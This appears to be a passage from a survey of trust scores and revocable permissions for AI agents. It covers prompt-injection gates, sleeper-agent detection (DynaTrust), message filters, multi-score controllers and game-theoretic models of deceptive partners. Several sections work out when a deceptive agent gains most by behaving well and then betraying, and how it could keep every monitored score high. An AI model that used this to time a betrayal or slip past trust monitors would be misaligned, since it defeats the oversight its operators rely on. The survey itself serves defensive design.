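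The gate worked well against malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and other material that agents read. On AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, it cut their success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test the gate without its trust score, so their results don't show how much the score contributed. The check on where a recipient's name came from could have stopped many attacks alone.

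The score penalizes honest agents heavily for false alarms. It starts at 0.8, loses 30% of its value after each suspicious event, and closes 1% of the gap to 1 after each normal one. One false alarm therefore lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal actions to return to 0.8 and send money again.

The gate also counts its own refusals as suspicious events. If the agent tries to send money after the false alarm, the gate refuses because the score is too low, and the refusal lowers the score to 0.39. A second try lowers it to 0.27. Below 0.3 the gate revokes all the agent's permissions, so an honest agent could lose them all by trying twice to make a legitimate payment. Even without retries, an agent that the gate wrongly flags once in 100 actions would have an average score of about 0.77, too low to send money. The gate approved the legitimate request in every trial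 across 23 settings, but those trials don't measure how often honest agents would lose permissions this way.

### Removing an agent after repeated failures

One way to reduce such errors is to wait for more evidence before taking drastic action. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for teams of language-model agents. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1, the maximum. When one agent sends another an instruction, a small language model screens it and lets it through if it is clearly harmless. Otherwise, a jury of agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

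The result then changes the sender's score, which is an average like the beta estimate but gives unsafe instructions far more weight than safe ones. If the score drops below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role but without the old agent's memory. This solves the problem if the memory was corrupted, but the replacement will still have any fault in the underlying model.

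Li and colleagues tested the system on teams that write software. Some of the programmers were *sleeper agents*, which work normally until a trigger makes them send harmful instructions. The tests included five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. The table shows averages over four agent frameworks and five language models, excluding attacks that the models refused on their own.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
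|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate after one failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Li and colleagues call the middle option "zero trust", but it is much stricter than the NIST approach, which checks every request without banning an agent after one failure.

Over 500 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, isolating an agent after one failure would stop about two more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than losing about 38 tasks. That is unlikely when a team of agents is writing a simple website, but quite possible when the team can change a bank's payment software.

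The trust history itself seems to help. When the researchers removed it and kept the screening and the jury, the system blocked between 5 and 21 percentage points fewer attacks, depending on the model and framework, and flagged more ordinary tasks by mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest. Its votes also take extra time and computing power.

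Waiting for evidence also delays the withdrawal of permissions. In one trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, a sleeper agent's trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and it didn't fall below 0.3 until turn 69. Before then, the system could still block individual instructions, but an attack that the screening missed would get through without lowering the score.

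### Records of flagged messages

The system in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also judges each message first and the agent later. A small language model reads every message, and simple classifiers use the model's internal activity to look for six faults: factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. The system blocks any message with any of these faults. It also keeps a record for each agent, and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 questions were faulty.

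In the main tests, the filter caught 77 to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7 to 10% of messages in normal work. These false alarms lowered accuracy. He and colleagues write that the loss was less than two percentage points, but their results show losses of 0.8 to 4.1 points.

The removal rule identified every attacker and removed no honest agent in any of the tests, which covered four kinds of attack on teams of four to six agents. This is plausible because honest agents were flagged far less often than attackers. An honest agent that sends 20 messages should expect about two flags, and the system would remove it only if it received 17.

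Removing the attacker helped most when it rewrote messages between agents to make the team refuse its task. On general reasoning questions, with the agents arranged in a chain, this attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 21% with the message filter, and 2% when the system could also remove the attacker. Another attack, which inserted errors into an agent's messages, raised the team's error rate to 63%. The filter cut this to 41%, and adding removal cut it to 40%. With the filter on and no attacker present, the team still made errors on 36% of questions, so there was little damage left for removal to prevent.

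The attackers in these tests misbehaved throughout. He et al. discuss agents that behave well before attacking and expect their system to expose such agents, but leave testing this to future work. The filter also looks for bad messages rather than unauthorised requests, so a team would still need access rules for who may see a password.

### Five scores instead of one

A single score can hide a serious weakness if an agent does well in most other respects. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, therefore give each agent five scores:

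- *epistemic*, for whether its claims are accurate and its confidence is justified
- *behavioural*, for whether it cooperates as intended
- *role*, for whether it keeps to its assigned job
- *social*, for whether it is accountable to the other agents
- *institutional*, for whether it follows the organisation's rules

A controller combines the five scores into one composite that stays close to the weakest. It raises each score to a negative power (−6 in the paper's simulation), takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the reciprocal of that power. If four scores are 0.8 and the fifth is 0.2, with equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.68 but the composite is only 0.26. An agent would keep a permission that requires 0.55 under the ordinary average but lose it under the composite. The controller also gives more weight to whichever kind of failure has recently caused the most harm.

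An agent that confidently states falsehoods is unreliable in any role, so a low epistemic score also lowers the other four scores before the controller combines them. The designer decides how much it lowers each one.

After every step, the controller updates the agent's scores and reassesses its permissions. Each permission has its own threshold for the composite score, and risky permissions can also require minimum values for particular scores. An agent whose composite score falls below a permission's threshold loses that permission at the next update, without anyone having to decide that the agent is malicious.

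### How reliable an honest agent has to be

Each of the five scores is the share of successes in the agent's record, with old results fading and failures counting extra. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its checks and each failure counts three times. Out of 100 checks it has 90 successes and 10 failures, and those failures count as 30. Its score settles around 90/120, or 0.75. In general, if *r* is the share of checks the agent passes and *w* is the weight of a failure, the score settles at

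*r* / (*r* + *w* × (1 − *r*)).

The rate of fading doesn't matter in the long run, because it shrinks successes and failures equally. The formula can also be turned round. To hold a score of θ (theta), an agent must pass a share of its checks equal to

*w*θ / (1 − θ + *w*θ).

If a permission requires a trust score of 0.8 and each failure counts three times as much as a pass, an agent needs a pass rate of 2.4 / 2.6, or 92.3%. An honest agent that passes 90% of its checks will usually lack the permission, however long it works.

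| Score required | Failures count once | Failures count triple | Failures count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 78.6% | 92.4% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

A designer who wants 92.3% reliability could instead count each failure once and set the threshold at 92.3%, but the score would then fall more slowly after a run of failures.

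The checks can also be wrong. An agent that never makes a mistake would still end up with a score of 0.75 if the checks wrongly failed it 10% of the time. Nothing the agent does can raise that score, though making the checks more accurate would help.

Agents also need to be more reliable than the table suggests, because a score fluctuates around its long-run value. At the fading rate in the paper's simulation, an agent that passes 95% of its checks has a typical score of 0.86, but bad luck would push the score below 0.8 about 9% of the time. The agent would then lose the permission even though it was no less reliable than before.

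Combining five scores raises the standard again. Suppose the agent is equally reliable on all five, and each of the other four scores is cut by half the percentage by which the epistemic score falls short of 1. If all five start at 0.75, the other four drop by 12.5% to about 0.66, and the composite is 0.67. To reach a composite of 0.8, the agent has to pass about 94.6% of its checks of every kind. An honest agent that is excellent in four respects and mediocre in the fifth may never qualify, even for a task where the fifth hardly matters.

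Strict thresholds make sense for permissions that could allow great damage. But if the controller denies an agent access to a tool it needs, somebody else has to do the work, and people may lower the threshold for all agents. It would be better to measure how often honest agents fail each check before choosing the threshold, as in the adjustment period that Rose and colleagues describe.

### What the proof assumes

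Nipu and colleagues say their controller resolves the trust-vulnerability paradox, in which higher trust leads agents to disclose more than they should. They prove that an agent can't keep a risky permission by behaving agreeably while its epistemic score collapses. With equal weights and a power of −6, the composite score is at most 1.31 times the weakest score. An agent that passes only 30% of its epistemic checks settles at an epistemic score of 0.125, so its composite can't stay above about 0.16, even if its other four scores are perfect.

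The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that a score has already fallen. The proof also assumes that each kind of check gives an informative signal, and that an agent that changes for the worse will fail one of them more often. That is reasonable in the case the paper examines, where an agent has started to state falsehoods with great confidence. But a deceptive agent may stay as accurate as before and change only how it uses its access. If no check detects this change, all five scores stay high and the theorem doesn't apply.

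More scores therefore help only if they measure different things. Five checks based on the same evidence will tend to miss the same problems, while a check on something the others don't cover, such as whether a payment matches an invoice, could reveal a great deal. The proof doesn't show whether the checks are good enough, so someone has to test them on agents known to have changed.

The simulation contained one artificial agent, with no language model, no secrets and no real tasks. For 80 steps the agent passed about 90% of its checks. Its pass rate on the epistemic checks then fell to 30%, while its behavioural pass rate stayed at 93%. The researchers built this warning signal into the simulation, so the results show how fast the controller reacts to a signal but not whether a real betrayal would produce one.

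Over 400 runs, the agent lost its risky permission after a mean of 3.1 steps and a median of two. This is surprisingly fast, because under the paper's update rule the epistemic score would take about ten steps to fall from 0.75 to the threshold of 0.55. The composite score was probably just above 0.55 before anything went wrong, because the links between the scores had already pulled it down. If so, an honest agent with 90% reliability would sometimes lose the permission by chance. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so it isn't clear how much false distrust would come with the quick response.

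### When revocation comes too late

How much a quick response helps depends on what an agent can do before it loses a permission. If the simulated agent could pay out $30 at each step, it would steal about $93 on average before it lost the permission to make payments. Withdrawing the permission would still prevent any later thefts. But an agent can email a password or delete the only copy of a file in one step, so even a controller that reacted at the next step would be too late.

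*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that withdraws authority at once and restores it slowly. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into one score and assigns the agent one of six levels of authority. After a sudden decline, it lowered the agent's level in the same step, while a rule that waits for three low scores in a row took two steps longer. But when the decline was gradual, the faster rule usually failed to respond and left agents with too much authority for longer than the slower one did. The researchers suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested it.

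A recovered agent waited 10.7 steps on average before the faster rule raised its level. Requiring four good scores in a row instead of two lengthened the average wait from 9.5 steps to 11.7. An agent's level also depended on its history, so two agents in the same current condition could be three levels apart. An agent that had once had a temporary fault might have much less authority than an equally reliable one.

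Revocation becomes more complicated when agents pass permissions on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. Each has a valid permission, but together they could buy two. The system can prevent this by reserving the item for one agent before the purchase starts. The effect of revocation then depends on how far the purchase has gone.

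A permission that an agent has passed on should also end when the original does. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden fall in an agent's reputation should cancel active permissions all the way down the chain. AGENTCAP makes this possible by checking every link in the chain before each action. It also lets an agent pass on permission only for the same action on the same resource, with no more uses or time than the agent has itself.

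Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent with a good reputation standing permission for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse. If the agent's trust score turns out to be wrong, the owner can withdraw the permission and undo the damage. But an irreversible action needs a precaution that works the first time. In the banking example, the recipient of every payment must appear in a trusted source, whatever the agent's trust score.

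## When following trust beats fixed caution

The seven kinds of scheme differ in how easily a counterpart can fake trustworthiness and how much harm it can do once trusted.

| Setting | Precaution that varies | Evidence behind the score | Who can fake it | Worst loss after trust is gained | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots | How fast the robot may approach a neighbour | The neighbour's observed motion | A robot that moves gently at first | A collision | Minimum distance, while the robot can still brake |
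| Agents with secrets | How much they reveal | None in the main experiment, which set trust by instruction | Anyone who can influence the instructions | A secret that nobody can take back | None, unless the agent never receives the data |
| Classic trust models | Whether to rely on a partner | The agent's own dealings | A partner that is honest in small deals | The largest deal, many times over | None |
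| Simulated marketplaces | Which seller to buy from | Purchases and other buyers' reports | A seller with many accounts | Every payment awaiting feedback | Only where sellers pledge trust or money |
| Public register | Whether to hire or pay in advance | Reviews from any wallet | Anyone who can pay the fees | The combined losses of all buyers who rely on the score | None |
| Teams that answer jointly | The weight of an answer | Test questions and spot checks | An agent that passes the tests | A wrong joint answer | The other members' votes, unless one agent can dominate |
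| Revocable permissions | Access to tools and files | Automatic checks | An agent whose misuse the checks miss | One irreversible action | In some designs, conditions that apply at every score |

Some trust scores are much harder to fake than others. A trading partner can win an agent's trust only by serving it well, so the agent benefits even if the partner later cheats. Forging a review on the public register costs a few cents at most and gives the agent nothing. A score of 0.9 therefore deserves more weight when it comes from the agent's own dealings than when it comes from strangers' reviews.

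The chance to recover varies too. A team can still discard a wrong answer, but an agent can't take back a password.

Few of the experiments compared trust-adaptive caution with the best fixed rule, so they don't settle which is better. They do show that it depends heavily on how the attackers behave. In the teams that answered jointly, for example, weights from a warm-up test helped against attackers that were wrong from the start but backfired against attackers that passed the test before attacking.

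### Why a hostile agent behaves well first

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In the models, people can show they are reliable only through their actions, such as consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Because others rely on people with good reputations, even an enemy can gain by acting like a friend for a while. Sobel also describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting that reputation.

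Each time the hostile agent behaves well, it passes up an immediate gain to keep its partner's trust. That trust loses value as the relationship nears its end, so the agent betrays its partner once the immediate gain is worth more.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a related example in which a board fills the same post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more capable candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and nothing if they don't. The board thinks this candidate has a two-thirds chance of being hostile. A hostile candidate earns 2 a term in the post by behaving well, 3 by betraying the board, and 1 if they are out of the post.

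A hostile candidate who betrays the board in the first term earns 3, then 1 in each of the other four terms, for a total of 7. One who behaves well for three terms earns 6 in those terms and an average of 4 in the last two, for a total of 10. In the fourth term, betrayal brings 3 now and 1 later. Good behaviour brings 2 now and, with an even chance of reappointment, an average of 2 later. Both choices are worth 4, and in the solution Salonen and Wiberg describe, the candidate betrays the board half the time. A hostile candidate still in the post in the last term always betrays the board.

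The board gains from trusting this candidate even though the candidate is probably hostile. It can expect a benefit of about 4.17 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate, because a hostile candidate does three terms of useful work before betraying the board, and the board then loses only one term's benefit. Three terms of useful work would do little to make up for a larger loss, such as an agent losing its customer database in the fourth term.

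Trust can also increase the temptation to betray. *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021) models an agent who deals with two rival intelligence organisations. The more one of them trusts the agent, the more the agent gains by working against it. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) studies a spy who may be secretly reading a target's messages and who reveals this by acting on them. Each period in which the spy doesn't act reasonably makes the target less suspicious, because a spy might already have acted. But the target then writes more openly, so a spy who has waited can gain more. Once the target is confident enough to stop disguising its messages, a spy who is still listening acts at once.

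A deceptive agent can also profit from many small lies. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. Honest advisers are then sometimes wrong, so a dishonest one can deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, calculate how far such lies can inflate a score. In their example, a refurbished-phone seller's score counts every fault the seller admits but only the lies that buyers detect. Suppose the seller lies about half of its faulty phones and buyers detect a fifth of the lies. Out of ten faulty phones, the score records five honest descriptions and one lie, so it settles at 5/6, or 0.83, although the seller is honest about only half of them.

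If the score changes slowly, a seller who alternates between building trust and exploiting it can't earn more than one who lies at the best steady rate. Alternating can earn more when demand is seasonal. Buyers who know the detection rate can correct the score, and the seller then gains nothing by managing it.

### How rising stakes affect the timing

An agent can start a new partner on small jobs and increase the stakes as trust grows. The rising stakes give a deceptive partner a reason to wait. Suppose it earns $10 from each honest deal and can steal the full stake once. After each deal, there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. If the stake stays at $1,000, waiting for the next deal is worth 10 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, so the partner steals immediately. If the stake will rise to $1,200 for the next deal, waiting is worth $1,090, so the partner stays honest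 for now.

Now suppose the stake starts at $100 and rises by 20% after each deal until it reaches $1,000. The deceptive partner does best by making 13 honest deals and stealing on the fourteenth, when the stake stops rising. The relationship has about a 25% chance of lasting that long, so the average theft is about $254, compared with $1,000 if the agent had offered the full stake at once. But honest partners also have to start with small deals. And if relationships never ended early, the deceptive partner would still steal $1,000, but later.

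*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) works out how fast the stakes should rise. In one of its examples, a manufacturer shares what it knows about demand with a retailer, who then sets the price. A biased retailer wants a different price than the manufacturer does, but may hide this to keep receiving accurate information. Once the retailer acts on its bias, the manufacturer stops sharing useful information.

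The biased retailer is equally willing to reveal itself now or later when each period's stakes are 4*b*² times the previous period's, where *b* measures how far apart their preferences are. With *b* = 1, the stakes must quadruple each period. The table applies the paper's formulas to its example of ten periods and a 90% chance that the retailer is biased.

| Period | Share of the total stakes | Chance that the retailer first acts on its bias |
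|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 40% |
| 9 | 18.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 10% |

The remaining 10% of retailers are unbiased and never betray the manufacturer. Of the biased ones, only one in nine still has the manufacturer's trust when three quarters of the business is at stake. The rest reveal themselves earlier and do less damage.

The manufacturer must know *b* to set this schedule. If the stakes rose faster, every biased retailer would wait for the larger gain. An agent rarely knows how much a partner could gain by betraying it, so it can't be sure whether raising the stakes will expose a deceptive partner or encourage it to wait.

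Some experimental evidence supports starting small. In online experiments in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, people who depended on a possibly biased partner earned more when the stakes grew than when the stakes stayed equal. *Starting Small and Commitment* studies partnerships in which either side may be untrustworthy. It finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate if the stakes start low enough, no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

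An agent can also plan for partners whose behaviour changes with the stakes. *The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Seymour, 2009) addresses "sneaky" agents that cooperate when little is at stake and turn greedy when rewards rise. Seymour's method estimates how trustworthy each partner is and uses that estimate to plan several steps ahead. In simulations, agents using it earned 3.8 times the average reward of agents using a simpler trust model. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the trust estimates may not explain the whole gain.

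### When relaxing pays

The expected-loss rule extends from one decision to a whole relationship. Suppose an agent deals 100 times with each counterpart, and a check costs $1 and stops 90% of betrayals. With fixed caution, the agent checks every dealing, while with trust-adaptive caution it stops checking after 20 clean dealings and resumes for good if the counterpart betrays it. Also suppose that out of every 100 counterparts, 99 are honest and one betrays the agent once, on dealing 21.

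Relaxing saves $80 on each honest counterpart, or $7,920 in total. It saves only $1 on the deceptive one, because the checks resume after the betrayal. But a check would have stopped that betrayal 90% of the time, so relaxing adds 0.9 × *L* to the expected loss, where *L* is the loss from a successful betrayal. It pays to relax if

0.9 × *L* < 7,921,

which means that *L* must be below about $8,800. If a share *d* of counterparts are deceptive, the limit is (80 − 79*d*) / (0.9*d*).

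| Share of counterparts that betray | Relaxing pays if a betrayal costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $88,800 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 5% | $1,690 |
| 10% | $801 |
| 25% | $268 |
| 50% | $90 |

A counterpart's own record is little help in determining which row applies. After 20 clean dealings, the beta estimate gives a 4.5% chance of failure on the next one. An agent relying on this estimate alone would keep checking whenever a betrayal could cost more than about $24. It can skip checks at much higher stakes if it knows that 99% of counterparts are honest, but it can learn that only from the records of many counterparts.

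Even a large sample leaves considerable doubt. If 3% of counterparts were deceptive, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of dealing with 100 counterparts without being betrayed. At 3%, the limit would be about $2,900 instead of $8,800. The share of deceptive counterparts can also rise once deceptive agents learn that the checks stop after 20 dealings. One more deceiver in every 100 counterparts would cut the limit from $8,800 to about $4,400.

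A longer trial doesn't help against deceivers who are willing to wait. If they all wait until the checks stop, extending the trial from 20 dealings to 50 adds 30 checks per counterpart and prevents no betrayals. The limit falls to about $5,500, because relaxing later saves less. A longer trial is useful if it catches counterparts that misbehave early or makes some deceivers give up.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of wrongly distrusting honest counterparts. Suppose 2% of checks wrongly flag an honest counterpart, and each false alarm costs $50 in delay and lost business. This raises the average cost of a check from $1 to $2, which also doubles the limit. The case for relaxing checks is therefore stronger when they do more harm to honest counterparts.

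### Random checks and deterrence

Checking only some dealings with trusted counterparts, chosen at random, is never the cheapest choice if the checks don't change how the counterparts behave. Suppose the agent checks half of the dealings after the trial. This halves both the saving from relaxing and the added risk, so the limit is still about $8,800. Below that amount, the agent would do better with no checks after the trial, and above it, with checks on every dealing.

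Random checks become worthwhile if they deter betrayal. Suppose a deceptive agent gains $1,000 if it succeeds and pays a $5,000 penalty if it is caught. If the agent checks a share *q* of dealings, the chance of catching a betrayal is 0.9*q*. The deceptive agent expects to gain

(1 − 0.9*q*) × 1,000 − 0.9*q* × 5,000 = 1,000 − 5,400*q*,

which is zero when *q* is about 18.5%. Checking slightly more often than that makes betrayal unprofitable.

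The 80 dealings after the trial would then need about 15 random checks, costing $15 per counterpart. Suppose each betrayal costs the agent $5,000 and 1% of counterparts would betray it if they expected to profit. Stopping the checks would cost about $51 per counterpart, mostly in expected losses, and checking everything would cost $80. Random checks are cheapest because they protect the agent even on the dealings it doesn't check.

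How many checks this takes depends on the gain and the penalty:

| Gain from a betrayal | Penalty if caught | Share of dealings to check |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,000 | 2.2% |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 18.5% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 74.1% |
| $1,000 | $500 | 74.1% |
| $1,000 | $100 | Not even 100% is enough |

An agent can deter cheating with far fewer checks if it limits how much it risks at a time. If it never risks more than $100, it needs to check about one dealing in 45. Penalties do little to deter a deceptive agent that can abandon its identity for free. If being caught costs such an agent less than about $111, it can profit from trying to steal $1,000 even when its partner checks every dealing, because one attempt in ten gets through. Deposits and permanent identities therefore help random checks work.

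Other agents also have to believe that the agent will keep checking. Once random checks deter everyone, the agent finds nothing and may be tempted to stop. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models this problem with a sender who builds a reputation for honesty and a receiver who builds one for vigilance. Everyone can see whether the receiver checks, but the receiver learns whether the sender was honest only by checking.

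In Lukyanov's model, checks become less frequent as the sender's reputation improves. A sender that cares more about the future also needs fewer checks, because it has more to lose. The receiver doesn't have to end the relationship after detecting one deception, since a temporary and visible punishment can deter the sender equally well. A temporary punishment also lets honest agents return after failing a check by mistake.

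### Checking past offenders more often

Caution that depends on an agent's record can also give that agent a reason to behave well. In 1988, the economist Harrington used this idea to explain why many firms obey regulations even though inspections are rare and fines are low. In his model, a regulator seldom inspects a trusted group of firms. If it catches one of them breaking the rules, it moves that firm to a second group, which faces more inspections and higher fines. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the trusted group.

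Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this with 114 students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Students in the trusted group had a 20% chance of inspection each round and paid a fine of 50 if caught breaking the rules. In the watched group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. In the most informative version, complying cost 200 a round, and a watched student who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group.

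In the watched group, complying cost 200 and the expected fine for breaking the rules was 150, so a student who considered just the current round would have broken them. But a student who complied had a 45% chance of moving back to the trusted group. With the best strategy, being in that group lowered future costs by about 277. Since the game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, the chance to move back was worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. This reduced the effective cost of complying to about 88, which is less than the expected fine.

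Students in the watched group complied 63% of the time. When a passed inspection gave them only a 10% chance of leaving that group, they complied 19% of the time. The prospect of regaining trust therefore had a large effect, although fewer students complied than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan found that the students responded to incentives but often made mistakes, especially when the best choice was only slightly better than the alternative.

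Adapting the inspections also made them more effective. If everyone followed the best strategy, the regulator would inspect about 29% of the time and firms would comply 31% of the time. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly would produce no compliance, even if every firm faced the higher fine, because the expected fine would be only 88. If the regulator treated all firms equally, it would have to inspect two thirds of the time to make them all comply.

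A serious drawback of this result is that the trusted firms are the ones that break the rules. Students in the trusted group complied only 11% of the time, as the theory predicts, because breaking the rules there had little consequence until an inspector caught them. Zeckhauser (2010) describes a model with a similar pattern, in which people with more recorded betrayals are less likely to betray again. The scheme may suit small violations that a regulator can tolerate, but an agent shouldn't use such light checks to guard a password or a large payment.

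A stricter version adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations if inspections are always accurate. But if inspectors sometimes mistake honest firms for offenders, every firm eventually enters the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every time, which is the most expensive form of fixed caution.

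Another option is to check an agent's past work when it is caught misbehaving. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment on tax audits in which people were more honest if a failed audit led to audits of previous years than if it led to audits of future ones. Someone who expects extra audits in future can behave well until they end, but can't change old tax returns. The method needs reliable records, and it can't undo the harm a betrayal has already caused.

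### Choosing precautions when trust is low

An agent can sometimes reasonably work with a counterpart it has little trust in. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011) considered groups that agents join and leave so often that few have time to build trust. Such a group can break down if agents deal only with partners they already trust. Burnett and colleagues therefore proposed a decision model in which an agent can add controls to make up for low trust, by monitoring the partner, offering it incentives to do good work or relying on the effect of reputation. In their simulations, the model helped agents decide whether to delegate work when trust was low.

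A small example shows how such a decision might work. Suppose a job is worth $50 if a partner does it well and costs $100 if the partner does it badly. With a stranger whose chance of success is 0.5, the agent would lose $25 on average, so it should not delegate the job without controls. If $10 of monitoring prevents 90% of the damage from bad work, the expected result is

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 10 = $10,

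and the agent should hire the stranger and monitor the work.

With these costs, the agent should refuse a partner whose chance of success is below 1/3, monitor one between 1/3 and about 0.89, and rely on a better one without monitoring. Below that middle range, even monitored work loses money on average, and above it, failures are too rare to justify the cost of monitoring.

An incentive works by changing the partner's behaviour. If a $10 bonus for good work raised the stranger's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent would expect to make 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = $12, slightly more than with monitoring. But a bonus of that size wouldn't stop a deceptive partner that expected to steal $1,000 on a later job.
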